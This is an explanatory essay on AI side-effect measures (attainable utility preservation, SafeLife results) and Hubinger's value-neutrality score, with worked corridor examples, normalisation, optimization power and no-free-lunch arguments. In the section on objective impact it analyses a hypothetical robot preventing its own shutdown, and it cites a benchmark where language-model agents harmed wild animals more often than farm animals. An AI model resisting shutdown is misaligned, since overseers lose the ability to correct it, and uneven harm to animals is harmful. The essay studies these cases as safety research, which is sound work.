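*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test and suggested that AUP would need further research before it could work in large, changing environments. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. An agent moves through the grid and earns rewards for building or removing certain patterns. It earns nothing for leaving green patterns alone, so the damage it does to them measures its side effects.

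In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks with a single auxiliary objective. They had an agent move at random, trained a small neural network to compress the agent's observations into one number, and used that number as the auxiliary reward. Compared with the same learning algorithm without a penalty, AUP had 27.8 per cent of the side effects and earned more reward on the easiest building task. On a building task in which new cells kept appearing at random, it had 39 per cent of the side effects and 111 per cent of the reward. The results were weaker on a more crowded version of the building task, where AUP had 63 per cent of the side effects and earned less reward, and on a task that involved removing patterns, where it avoided only about a quarter of the side effects.

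A cruder method, which penalized the agent for every cell that differed from its starting state, prevented more damage than AUP on some of these tasks. But it reduced the agent's reward more, and the agent usually got no reward on tasks where new cells kept appearing. Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the levels used for training, and AUP's results varied with the choice of levels. They couldn't explain why AUP worked worse with four or eight auxiliary objectives than with one, when adding objectives had reduced side effects in the gridworlds.

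They suspected that one objective was enough because destroying a pattern makes a wide range of objectives harder to achieve. If so, AUP works well when side effects harm most objectives at once. Neutrality instead concerns cases where some objectives benefit more than others.

There is little evidence from language models. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies a penalty of the same form as AUP's to language-model agents, but replaces the attainable utilities with scores from other models acting as overseers. In one text adventure, the agent's rate of ethical violations fell from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent at about the same reward. But the overseers rated things like harm and honesty rather than what the agent could still achieve, so the result supports comparing actions with a cautious baseline more than it supports AUP itself. *Estimating the Empowerment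 of Language Model Agents* (2025) is closer to AUP in one respect, because empowerment measures how much control an agent has over its future without reference to a particular goal. However, the paper uses empowerment to evaluate agents' capabilities, not to limit their side effects.

### Hubinger's score, term by term

Turner also wrote about AUP in *Reframing Impact* (2019), a series of essays he posted under the name TurnTrout. He hoped an impact measure might stop a powerful agent with an imperfect objective from ruining things. Hubinger was sceptical, and wrote *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* partly in response. Engineers normally add an impact measure to the training objective. Hubinger argued that improving this objective doesn't help much if the worry is that a trained model might pursue something else. If the worry is that the objective leaves things out, the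 measure would have to cover basically everything people care about, and he didn't see what it would then contribute.

He was more optimistic about using the mathematics to check a planner. He proposed

neutrality(f, Y) = stdev{V_y(f(y)) − V_y(no-op) : y ∈ Y}

V_y(f(y)) is the value, under objective y, of the policy that the planner returns for y, and V_y(no-op) is the value under y if the system does nothing. Subtracting the second from the first gives the gain, which excludes value that would have been achieved anyway. The formula measures the spread of these gains by taking their standard deviation across the objectives in Y, which shows how far the gains typically lie from their average. It assumes that the values of different objectives are in comparable units.

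If every objective gains equally, the spread is zero. A higher number means less neutrality, despite the name of the formula.

In the corridor the no-op scores 0, so each gain is just the value of the policy. The unlimited planner has gains of 0.81, 0.656 and 0.430, which average 0.632. They differ from the average by 0.178, 0.024 and −0.202. The average of the squared differences is 0.0243, and its square root gives a spread of about 0.16. The planner that searches 4 steps ahead has gains of 0.81, 0.656 and 0, with a spread of about 0.35. The score therefore distinguishes the planner that achieves no gain for the owner of the farthest mark.

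It is less informative about planners with an even smaller cap:

| Steps the planner can search | Gain for the 2-step mark | Gain for the 4-step mark | Gain for the 8-step mark | Average gain | Spread of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.656 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| 8 or more | 0.81 | 0.656 | 0.430 | 0.63 | 0.16 |

When the cap rises from 1 step to 2, one owner benefits and nobody loses, yet the score goes from perfect to the worst in the table. Training planners to have a low spread could therefore produce planners that do nothing. It would be safer to look at the average gain as well, which in this example rises with every improvement to the search. Even then, the spread reveals little about hidden aims. Adding a detour to the power socket on every errand would reduce the unlimited planner's spread to 0.13.

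### Why the vertical bars had to go

Hubinger's first version of the formula kept the vertical bars from AUP. In a comment, Turner suggested a version without them, and Hubinger agreed and edited the post.

Suppose one owner wants a robot to deliver parcels and another wants it to keep its battery full. Compared with doing nothing, the planner's policy for the parcels is 0.3 better, and its policy for the battery is 0.3 worse because it sends the robot around the building looking for a better charger. Taking absolute values makes both gains 0.3 and the spread zero, so the planner is scored as perfectly neutral even though it helps one owner and harms the other. Without absolute values, the gains are 0.3 and −0.3, the average is zero and the spread is 0.3.

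AUP needs the absolute value because an agent that greatly increases its own abilities may be as worrying as one that destroys things. A neutrality score, however, has to distinguish gains from losses, because an owner whose goal the planner sets back is worse off than one whose goal it advances.

### One distribution or two?

Hubinger noted three differences between the two formulas. AUP rates a single action while his score rates a whole policy, AUP takes an average while his score takes a standard deviation, and only AUP uses absolute values. He didn't consider the first difference a real one. He concluded that impact and neutrality could be seen as the first and second moments of one distribution. Moments are statistics, such as the mean, that describe a distribution's shape.

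The vertical bars make this inexact. For changes of 0.3 and −0.3, the mean is zero, but AUP would give an average change of 0.3. A larger difference, which Hubinger didn't list, is that AUP measures how one action affects every objective. His score never applies the same policy to several objectives, because each policy f(y) counts only towards the objective y that the planner was given.

Attainable utilities are calculated as if the robot will do as well as possible after its next action, so they don't depend on which planner it has. In the corridor, a step forward has an AUP penalty of 0.11 whether the limited or the unlimited planner chose it. Given the objective for the farthest mark, the limited planner returns "stay", which always has a penalty of zero, so AUP gives the best possible rating to the behaviour that makes this planner unfair.

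Taking the standard deviation of AUP's distribution produces a different measure. It gives the spread of a single action's side effects, meaning how unevenly the action changes the attainable utilities of objectives the planner was not given. Shah proposed something close to this in his newsletter summary, writing that one could measure an action's neutrality by replacing AUP's mean with a standard deviation. He considered the switch from actions to policies a minor difference.

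A maze with two one-way doors, which Turner described in a comment, shows that the spread of gains can be zero when the spread of side effects is not. Suppose there are two destinations behind each door, and all four are 4 steps from the entrance, counting the step through the door. The unlimited planner can take the robot to any of them, so every objective gains 0.656 and the spread of gains is zero. Suppose one owner then sends the robot to a destination on the left. Once the robot has gone through the left door, the other destination on the left is slightly closer than if the robot had waited, and both destinations on the right are out of reach. Attainable utility changes by 0.066 for the other destination on the left and by −0.590 for each destination on the right, so the spread of side effects is 0.31.

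An owner who shares the robot with the others and whose destination is on the right will care more about the spread of side effects than the spread of gains. Turner described his version of the measure as a way to detect opportunity costs, which fits this use.

### Is a large impact a loss of neutrality?

In *Reframing Impact*, Turner distinguished objective impact, which matters to agents with almost any goal, from impact that matters only to some. He argued that objective impact, power and opportunity cost were all aspects of a broader phenomenon, and Hubinger wanted to add neutrality as another. Hubinger proposed that an action has objective impact to the extent that it changes which values control which resources. Going through a one-way door fits this description because it helps an agent reach some destinations at the expense of others.

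Turner objected that avoiding deactivation is good for almost all goals, so there should be hardly any spread. Suppose the robot in the maze is still at the entrance and will shut down unless it spends its next step preventing this. It can still reach any of the four destinations if it prevents the shutdown, but none if it doesn't.

| Action | Change for the other left-hand destination | Change for each right-hand destination | Average size of the changes | Spread of side effects |
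|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going through the left door | +0.066 | −0.590 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Preventing the shutdown | +0.590 | +0.590 | 0.59 | 0 |

Preventing the shutdown has the larger impact by AUP's measure without the scaling, but it is perfectly neutral by the spread of side effects. If objective impact just meant a lack of neutrality in this sense, a robot that prevented its own shutdown would have had no objective impact.

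Hubinger replied that he had been thinking of how resources are distributed among all the agents in the world. On that reading, preventing the shutdown isn't neutral, because whoever wanted to switch the robot off has lost control of it and the robot can go on working for somebody else.

The table doesn't show this because it lists what the robot could do for each objective, not what each owner could get. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that the futures AUP protects are likewise the agent's own options. A robot may be able to go to somebody's mark and still never go there. It may also do harm that leaves its own options almost unchanged. *HarvestBench* (2026) tested whether language-model agents would give something up to avoid driving over animals, and every model drove over wild animals more often than farm animals. This uneven harm might hardly affect an AUP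 penalty unless the auxiliary objectives include something about animals.

The spread of gains tests for equal service, one of the three meanings of neutrality. The spread of side effects tests for another, an unchanged balance, but only to the extent that the agent's own options reflect what other people can achieve. AUP's penalty also tests for an unchanged balance, but less precisely. An action that changes none of the attainable utilities can't have shifted the balance between them, but a large penalty may come from equal changes, which leave the balance as it was. None of these measures tests for the third meaning, that the planner has added no aims of its own.

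### Choosing the objectives and the baseline

All three measures depend on which objectives are in the set. In her AXRP interview, Krakovna said it was probably impossible to build an impact measure that is both useful and independent of what people value. She cited Stuart Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water was ordinary, but the loss may be serious if it was special in some way, and the robot can't tell which it was without knowing something about people's preferences. Krakovna was not very troubled by this, because designers could put some information about preferences into the measure.

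The choice of objectives is harder to avoid for the neutrality score than for AUP. AUP can use random objectives because a side effect that interferes with the right objective will often interfere with some of the others. But a planner may serve one objective poorly without serving the others poorly, so the score doesn't reflect the limited planner's neglect of the farthest mark unless Y includes that mark.

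Both formulas also need a no-op, and Krakovna pointed out that doing nothing is easy to define in a toy environment but not in the real world. The corridor robot's no-op is to stay where it is, but an engineer could reasonably define it as finishing the previous errand. If that errand was to the nearest mark, the owner of that mark would get 0.81 without any new planning. The unlimited planner's gains would then be 0, 0.656 and 0.430, and the spread would rise from 0.16 to 0.27, although neither the planner nor the corridor had changed. Overman and Bayati used text adventures that had no option to do nothing, so they took the action with the fewest ethical violations as the baseline.

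### Experiments that nobody seems to have run

According to Wei Dai's notes on the post, Hubinger meant the formula as a starting point, not necessarily as something close to the final solution. Hubinger later listed further work. He wanted to remove the need for a set Y that contains every value people care about, and to avoid calculating the value of a whole policy over the situations a system will meet in use, since nobody can sample those in advance. He also suggested adapting other impact measures in the same way and running experiments with reinforcement learning.

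Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. The forum lists seven later posts that link to Hubinger's, the last from March 2021, and none of their titles suggests such an experiment.

A small version would not be difficult. AUP already requires the agent to learn a policy for each auxiliary objective, and the gridworld experiments usually used 30 objectives. A researcher could run each policy, measure how well it achieved its objective, subtract the value of doing nothing, and calculate the spread of the results. The planner being tested would be the training procedure, which Hubinger warned might favour simple proxies.

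The SafeLife experiments hint at what such a test might find. When Turner and colleagues based the auxiliary objectives on several numbers instead of one, the agent had more trouble learning to pursue them, so the same training procedure may have worked better for the simpler objectives. But each auxiliary objective had its own reward scale, and they warned that these rewards were not comparable across trials. Subtracting a baseline and taking the standard deviation would therefore not have given a meaningful score.

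## Comparing objectives that differ in scale and difficulty

The unlimited planner in the corridor does as well as possible for all three owners, but its spread of gains is still 0.16 because the marks are at different distances. A more useful score would separate planning quality from the distance to each mark.

### Units and impossible goals

Like distance, the scale of the rewards distorts the raw score, because the numbers in a utility function have no natural unit. Raising the reward for the farthest mark from 1 to 10 changes neither what its owner wants nor how the robot walks there. But it raises the unlimited planner's gain for that mark from 0.43 to 4.30, and the spread of gains from 0.16 to 1.68.

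The choice of units can also hide a bias. Suppose a developer measures each objective in whatever unit makes the planner's gain equal to 1. Any planner that achieves something for every owner then has a spread of zero, even if it helps one owner as much as possible and another hardly at all. Hubinger noted that his formula needs comparable units, but he didn't explain how to find them.

A commenter on his 2019 post pointed out that some goals can't be advanced at all, such as increasing the number of perpetual motion machines, which the laws of physics rule out. If Y contains both this goal and one that a good planner can advance, such as increasing the number of paperclips, even a planner that everyone would consider neutral will have a large spread. The commenter thought some kind of normalisation might fix this, but wasn't sure how.

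Suppose a fourth owner has a mark behind a solid wall at the end of the corridor. Neither planner gains anything for this owner. The unlimited planner's spread nearly doubles, to 0.31, while the limited planner's rises from 0.35 to 0.37. The score now differs little between the planner that neglects the farthest reachable mark and the one that doesn't.

### Dividing by the best possible gain

A simple repair is to divide each gain by the largest gain that any planner could achieve for the same objective:

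normalised gain = (V_y(f(y)) − V_y(no-op)) / (V_y(best policy) − V_y(no-op))

The units cancel, because a larger reward increases the top and bottom of the fraction equally. For the mark behind the wall, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so the tester has to leave that objective out. The other three give these results:

| Steps the planner can search | 2-step mark | 4-step mark | 8-step mark | Average | Spread |
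|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 8 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The unlimited planner now has a perfect score, with a spread of zero. The planner that can search only one step has the same score even though it achieves nothing, so the average is still worth reporting. A planner that sends the robot to the power socket before every errand also has a spread of zero, because every owner gets 81 per cent of the best possible gain.

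Owners with equal normalised gains can still end up unequally well off. Here the owner of the farthest mark gets 0.43 and the owner of the nearest gets 0.81. The normalised score is the better guide to whether the planner is at fault, but predicting which values will end up with the most resources also requires the raw gains.

The normalised score can also exaggerate a small loss. At a discount factor of 0.9, a mark 100 steps away is worth less than 0.00003 at the start. A planner that searches only 50 steps ahead gets a normalised gain of 0 for that mark, the same score it would get for ignoring a mark right next to the robot.

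The main drawback of this repair is that the tester has to know the best possible result, which can rarely be known outside toy examples like the corridor. The tester could instead use the best result any existing system has achieved, but this would hide any weakness that all existing systems share. If every robot on the market searched only 4 steps ahead, the best known gain for the farthest mark would be zero. The tester might conclude that this mark was as unreachable as the one behind the wall and leave it out, which would give the limited planner a perfect score.

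### Measuring skill in bits

Hubinger's 2020 post on strategy-stealing suggests a repair that doesn't require the optimum. It compares a system with random choice, using an idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Rank all possible outcomes by how much the system's owner would like them, and find the share that are at least as good as the outcome the system achieved. The smaller this share, the more impressive the achievement. Optimization power expresses the share in bits:

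optimization power = −log2(share of outcomes at least as good)

An outcome in the top eighth of possible outcomes scores 3 bits, and one in the top 1/1,024 scores 10. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good. The score depends only on how the outcomes rank, so multiplying the owner's rewards by 10 doesn't change it.

This formula rates a single outcome, or a single action if one ranks actions instead. A trained model acts in many situations with varying results, so Hubinger wanted a rating for the model as a whole. He used quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor had proposed for a different purpose. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by her research institute, MIRI, gives the example of a system that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market. If its utility function leaves out market crashes, the system may cause one. A quantilizer is meant to be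 safer because it ranks the available actions and picks one at random from the top fraction q, rather than looking for the best one. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the best tenth. Hubinger compares this to drawing ten actions at random and keeping the best.

To rate a model M on an objective U, one looks for the fraction q* at which a quantilizer would do as well as the model on average. The model's optimization power is then

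opt_U(M) = −log2 q*

Hubinger defines q* as the smallest fraction whose quantilizer is at least as good as the model. But quantilizers do better as the fraction shrinks, so the fraction that matches the model must be the largest one that meets this condition.

The new neutrality score is the spread of these ratings over the set of objectives:

stdev{opt_U(train(U)) : U ∈ Y}

Here train is a training procedure that takes an objective and returns a model, so it takes the place of the planner f in the original formula. Suppose a developer uses the same procedure to train one model to make money and another to improve public health. The first does as well as a 1/1024-quantilizer and the second as well as a 1/8-quantilizer. These results correspond to 10 bits and 3 bits, with an average of 6.5 and a spread of 3.5. Matching the first model by luck would take about a thousand random attempts, and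 matching the second about eight.

Hubinger argues that this makes easy and hard goals comparable. Improving public health may be harder than making money, but a random action has the same 1 per cent chance of being in the top 1 per cent for either goal.

However, bits don't measure benefit. Going from 9 bits to 10 might double a company's profits or add a few pounds to them. The formula also has no term for effort. In the LessWrong forum discussion *how to measure optimisation power*, one participant called Yudkowsky's measure "of little practical use". Another replied that it already accounts for memory and computing time, because an AI that calculates forever without achieving anything has no optimization power. This is true if there is a deadline. Without one, a system that takes a minute to reach 10 bits for profit and a year to reach 10 bits for public health would have a spread of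 zero. A fair test would therefore give every objective the same time and computing power.

Testers can estimate low ratings by sampling. A few thousand random attempts would be enough to recognise a 10-bit performance, but a 40-bit one would take more than a trillion. Yudkowsky points out that even a trillion random rearrangements of the letters in a book would be far too few to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. He accepts that nobody can calculate exact optimization power for most real problems, and offers the measure as an ideal to guide cruder methods. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (mattmacdermott, 2023) reviews several other definitions and asks whether optimization could have a standard measure, as information does.

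### Goals with a ceiling

To measure the corridor planners in bits, we can compare them with a random robot that steps forward, steps back or stays put with equal probability at each moment. This robot takes the shortest route to the 2-step mark one time in 9, to the 4-step mark one time in 81, and to the 8-step mark one time in 6,561.

| Planner | 2-step mark | 4-step mark | 8-step mark | Spread |
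|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 3.2 bits | 6.3 bits | 12.7 bits | 4.0 |
| Searches 4 steps | 3.2 bits | 6.3 bits | 0 bits | 2.6 |

According to this score, the planner that neglects the farthest owner is the more neutral of the two, because the score for each owner's goal has a maximum. A planner can do no better than take the shortest route, and one random robot in nine takes the shortest route to the nearest mark, so no planner can score more than 3.2 bits for that mark.

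Hubinger recognized that q* may be undefined for flat utility functions, which give many actions the same value. If all actions in the top 0.1 per cent are equally good, for example, quantilizers that pick from smaller and smaller fractions all do equally well. He suggested excluding these cases by requiring that a stricter quantilizer always do better. None of the goals in the corridor meets this condition. Perpetual motion fails it completely, because every action produces the same number of machines, and every planner gets 0 bits.

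Many cases fall between these extremes. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* described a range from fair roulette, where intelligence makes no difference, through blackjack, where it helps slightly, to chess and Go, where it matters a lot. A planner with a perfect strategy for both blackjack and chess might still score far more bits of optimization on chess.

Hubinger's condition would rule out many everyday goals. Someone who wants to catch the nine o'clock train gains nothing by reaching the platform six minutes early instead of five. Making money has no such limit. Suppose Sundar Pichai's AI keeps his family as safe as any AI could, but random choices would usually have kept them safe too. The AI would score few bits for safety and might score many for profit, and the difference would wrongly suggest a bias toward profit.

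A tester could divide the bits for each goal by the most that any planner could achieve for it. In the corridor, this gives 1, 1 and 1 for the unlimited planner and 1, 1 and 0 for the limited one, the same scores as the first repair. But the tester again has to know the optimum.

### What counts as a random choice

Optimization power also depends on the prior, the probability distribution from which one draws the random actions. Suppose an AI writes one version of some code that barely passes a project's tests and another that barely satisfies the project's maintainers. If the prior is professional programmers' drafts, and half of them would pass the tests and an eighth would satisfy the maintainers, the AI's optimization power is 1 bit for the first objective and 3 bits for the second, with a spread of 1. If the prior is beginners' drafts, the shares might be 1 in 8 and 1 in 1,024. The same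 two versions of the code would then score 3 bits and 10 bits, with a spread of 3.5.

Yudkowsky notes that people use a prior of this kind when they judge machines. They aren't impressed by a solution that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee would struggle to find it.

Hubinger leaves the prior open but suggests a universal prior for general use. This prior gives much more weight to policies that short computer programs can produce than to policies that need long ones. Under this prior, a goal that only complicated policies can achieve takes more optimization power than a goal that simple policies can achieve.

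A commenter objected that the universal prior could treat an enormously complicated policy as simple. Suppose somebody in a very simple universe writes down a policy in a prominent place. Even if the policy filled trillions of pages, a short program could produce it by simulating the universe and reading it off.

The length of a program also depends on the programming language. If a language has a one-letter command for walking to the farthest mark, the policy that does this is very short, so a planner scores few bits for finding it. The same problem arises in Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's formal definition of machine intelligence, which uses a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Hibbard (2008) showed that their measure can be biased unless one restricts the choice of machine. Anyone who used a universal prior to test for neutrality would likewise have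 to choose the language without favouring some of the goals.

### Correcting for the length of the objective

Even with a fair language, a universal prior usually gives less weight to programs that pursue complicated goals. A program usually has to contain a description of its goal, so a longer description makes the program longer. A program with a complicated goal therefore scores more bits than one with a simple goal, even if both plan in the same way.

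A commenter on Hubinger's 2020 post called the resulting variation "spurious" and suggested correcting for the objective's description length. Hubinger agreed. Another commenter asked whether this meant adding the length to the optimization power before taking the standard deviation. The first commenter had based the suggestion on their own definition of intelligence, which implies subtracting the length instead.

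Suppose one goal takes 5 bits to describe and another takes 25, and a training procedure adds 10 bits of planning skill to each. The models then have 15 and 35 bits, with a standard deviation of 10. Subtracting the description lengths leaves 10 bits for each model and a standard deviation of zero.

The correction can also reveal a bias that doesn't show in the raw scores. If both models had 30 bits before the correction, the spread would be zero. Subtracting the bits needed to describe each goal would leave 25 bits of planning skill for the simple goal and only 5 for the complicated one, which is the imbalance Hubinger worries about.

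The second commenter doubted that the correction was right for a program with a single goal written into its code. Such a program may use a method that would work equally well for any goal, but it pursues only that one. The commenter argued that the program isn't really compatible with strategy-stealing, even if a small change could make it so, and that a good definition should reflect this difference.

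Part of the disagreement is about what to test. Suppose a factory sells corridor robots with the distance to the mark fixed in their software. For an engineer who can change that distance from 2 steps to 8, the planner is neutral, because the same software can serve any owner. But a customer who can't edit the software has a robot that only goes to the 2-step mark. Hubinger's formula rates the training procedure, which corresponds to the factory, so a factory that makes equally good robots for every mark gets a perfect score even though each robot is useless to most owners.

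It then matters to the owners who can order a new robot and how much it costs. A third commenter proposed measuring how hard it is to change a system's goal separately from how well the system pursues the new goal. This seems better than combining the two into one score. For example, a company might sell systems that would serve any goal equally well after retraining, but charge so much for retraining that only its largest customers could afford it.

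### Why the set can't contain every conceivable objective

Developers can't avoid arguments about which objectives to test by including all of them, at least for planners that search by trial and error. The reason follows from a result that Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*.

They considered programs that look for good points in a finite space and learn the value of a point only by trying it. A problem assigns a value to every point, much as an objective does. Let y be a problem, m the number of different points a program has tried, and d the sequence of values it has found. For any two programs a₁ and a₂,

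Σ_y P(d | y, m, a₁) = Σ_y P(d | y, m, a₂)

where the sum runs over all possible problems. In other words, any sequence of results is equally common for both programs once one adds up all the problems. If a program does better than another on some problems, it must do worse on the rest.

Suppose a robot has time to open two of three closed boxes, each of which may or may not contain a prize. There are eight possible arrangements. Whichever box the robot opens first, and however it chooses the second based on the result, it finds at least one prize in six of the eight. Opening one box gives no information about the others, because every combination of contents appears exactly once.

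If finding a prize counts as 1 and finding none as 0, every fixed rule for opening the boxes has an average of 0.75 and a spread of 0.43. Similarly, in larger problems, a program that always moves uphill and one that always moves downhill have the same average success at finding peaks across all possible landscapes, and the same spread. A neutrality score over every conceivable objective would therefore be the same for all such programs and couldn't help anyone choose between them.

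The theorem doesn't directly apply to the corridor planners, which are given the locations of the marks and don't have to find them by trial and error. Wolpert and Macready exclude methods that explicitly use a problem's structure. But even a planner that can read its objective would struggle with most conceivable objectives. If there are 300 possible outcomes and an objective labels each one good or bad, there are about 10^90 objectives. Most follow no pattern, so the only way to state them is to list nearly all the labels. The real world has so many more possible outcomes that no computer could store such a list. Yudkowsky similarly says that optimization would be futile for someone with completely disordered preferences.

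People rarely have goals like these, which is why search programs are useful in practice. Wolpert and Macready accept that no practical class of problems contains every possible problem in equal proportion. They argue that a program works well when it suits the problems people give it. Years of research on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, have produced programs suited to the versions that interest researchers. Structure in the problems helps only if the program's designer knows about it and uses it. Strauss and Balasubramanian, in *No Free Lunch*, suggest that many papers on new methods would never appear if authors had to explain how they had got around the theorem.

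### Choosing a smaller set

A useful neutrality score therefore needs a limited set of objectives, and choosing that set is a value judgement. A planner that refuses to help poisoners is biased if the set Y includes poisoning people, and may be neutral if it doesn't. Most people would leave poisoning out because they think it is wrong, not because the mathematics of planning requires it.

The spread also depends on how many goals of each kind are tested. The limited planner has a normalised spread of 0.47 with the three original owners. With seven more owners whose marks are within 4 steps, the spread falls to 0.30. With 99 nearby owners and one distant one, it is 0.10, although the distant owner still gets nothing. Hubinger allows Y to be a probability distribution instead of a set, so a tester could give rare goals more weight. Reporting the lowest normalised gain alongside the spread would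 be simpler, and the lowest gain would be 0 in all three cases.

There is a good case that Hubinger's choice for Y, the values people might actually want an AI to pursue, is enough. We test for neutrality to find out whether some people's goals will lose out to other people's. If nobody wants grains of dust arranged in a particular random pattern, a planner that is bad at arranging them doesn't put anyone at a disadvantage.

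Equal service is also more plausible for such a set. People's goals concern the same world, with the same roads, laws and physics, so much of what a planner learns for one goal is useful for others. Christiano's argument that most strategies involve gathering flexible resources also supports this. The no-free-lunch theorem allows a planner to be good at all of these goals, because the offsetting losses can fall on goals that nobody has.

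Deciding which goals people might have is harder. A list that developers write today will reflect what they and their customers want, and may leave out values that people haven't worked out yet, which were part of Christiano's concern. Developers could make up for some of these gaps by asking outsiders to choose some of the test goals and keep them secret until training is over. Good results on those goals would be some evidence that the planner could also serve goals missing from the list. The evidence would be weaker for goals unlike any in the test, since a trained planner may have learned to represent the world in a way that suits some goals better than others.

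## How values enter a planner that was given none

The limited planner in the corridor neglects the owner of the farthest mark, although the engineer who capped its search only wanted to save computation. Similarly, philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can give advice without relying on their own values. They disagree mostly about which decisions an adviser can leave to the client, and planner designers face the same question.

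### Can advice be free of values?

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists make ethical judgements in the course of their work, and not only when they choose what to study. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone who checks a drug for a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should demand more certainty than someone who checks a batch of belt buckles for defects.

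Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose tests show that a batch of polio vaccine is probably free of active virus. A physician who might give it to a child needs more certainty than a vet who might give it to a pet monkey, so no single verdict suits both. If the scientist tells them the probability instead, each can decide according to what is at stake.

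Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this probability is correct, and must have decided how sure to be about that. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view, and admitted that these difficulties might be fatal to it.

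A more recent defence of neutral advice allows scientists to recommend actions, provided they make the recommendation conditional on the client's goals. Schurz (2024), in *Hypothetical value judgements*, gives the example of a possible earthquake. Let p be the probability of the earthquake, C_low the cost of evacuating and C_high the cost of being at home when it strikes. Staying at home is better if

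p < C_low / C_high

When the probability of an earthquake is 5 per cent, a seismologist can advise people to leave if they consider being caught in it more than 20 times as bad as evacuating. A parent with small children and a farmer with animals to look after may then make different decisions. Schurz adds that the advice must mention side effects. For example, breaking through a wall lets fresh air into a room, but most people who want fresh air would rather open a window.

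Schurz also thinks Rudner's regress ends quickly. If a risk of about 5 per cent might really be anything from 4 to 6, the client can use the middle of the range or its limits. Uncertainty about the range itself makes no further practical difference.

In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele disputes that advisers can avoid value judgements in this way. The paper defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by appealing to the difference between private and public decisions.

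### What a complete objective leaves undecided

A planner's output has the same form as Schurz's advice, since f(y) amounts to "if the objective is y, follow this policy". A complete objective also specifies how bad mistakes are, so this doesn't have to be built into the planner.

Suppose a floor panel in the corridor has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing, and the robot can avoid it by taking a slower route. If the world model contains this probability, the planner can send the robot over the panel for an owner who wouldn't mind a fall and around it for an owner with fragile cargo. But if the world model only labels the panel "safe", whoever set the threshold for that label has already made the decision for both owners. This is the problem Rudner raised, and keeping the probability, as Jeffrey proposed, solves it.

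It works less well when the planner can't keep every probability or compare every plan. A designer then has to decide what to leave out of the world model and when to stop the search. The objective could guide these decisions, for instance by making the planner search longer when more is at stake. But working out how much is at stake also takes computation, so the planner needs some rule to follow before it has used the objective.

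Schurz's defence has a similar limit. The philosopher Heather Douglas had objected that values influence research long before anyone calculates a final probability. Someone studying whether dioxin causes cancer, for instance, has to classify the borderline lesions found in rats. Schurz replies that researchers can mark these cases and leave them out. They also have to balance false alarms against missed dangers, but more data reduces both. In his example with groups of 100 rats, a test with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm has a 15 per cent risk of missing a 15-point rise in cancer. With groups of 2,000, both risks can fall far below 0.01 per cent.

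This is a good answer for a laboratory that can afford 2,000 rats, but with only 100 it has to choose which mistake to risk more often. A planner on a fixed budget has to make the same choice.

### Stopping the search

The corridor has only 6,561 plans that last 8 moments, and the robot could skip most of them because so many end in the same place. In a complicated world, different plans mostly lead to different situations, and there are soon too many to check. With 10 possible actions, going from 4 moments to 8 raises the number of plans from 10,000 to 100 million.

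Removing the cap isn't generally an option, since a planner might then search forever for a reward that doesn't exist. But discounting limits how much value any cap can cause the planner to miss. At a discount factor of 0.9, a single reward of 1 that arrives after 44 steps is worth less than 0.01 at the start. A planner that searches 43 steps ahead therefore can't lose more than 0.01 for any of the corridor's owners. If the owners are more patient and use a factor of 0.99, the planner has to search 458 steps ahead to guarantee the same limit.

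These guarantees concern the raw gain. The normalised gain for a mark beyond the cap is still zero.

Chess programs use a different remedy, which is to stop the search after some number of moves and estimate the value of the position reached. With accurate estimates, even the planner that searches 4 steps would get the robot to the farthest mark, because a position 4 steps from that mark would score higher than the starting point. But if a designer trains the estimates on errands to nearby marks, they may be useless for distant ones, and the bias would then come from the estimates instead of the search.

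A planner that serves several owners also needs a way to divide its computing time. Suppose that to reach an owner's mark, it has to examine every plan of the necessary length, which means 9 plans for the nearest mark, 81 for the middle one and 6,561 for the farthest. If each owner gets enough time for 81 plans, the planner doesn't reach the farthest mark. If each owner gets as much time as their mark requires, the owner of the farthest mark uses almost 99 per cent of the total. Equal shares and equal results are both reasonable ideas of fairness, and the designer has to pick one or let the owners negotiate.

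### World models trained on one objective

A world model can be biased towards an objective by what it leaves out. Grimm (2020) argues in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* for leaving things out deliberately, because an agent has limited capacity and should use it for whatever helps it plan.

The principle relies on Bellman updates, the basic step in calculating values. An update sets the value of a situation to the next reward plus the discounted value of the situation that follows. Two models are value equivalent, for given sets of policies and value functions, if they produce the same updates for all of them. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) explains that a value-equivalent model can ignore aspects of the environment that are irrelevant to the task.

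In the corridor, a model built for the nearest mark can merge every position beyond that mark into one. The owner gets a reward only for the first visit, so nothing beyond it affects the total. The model would evaluate every policy correctly for this owner, but it would not help find the other two marks.

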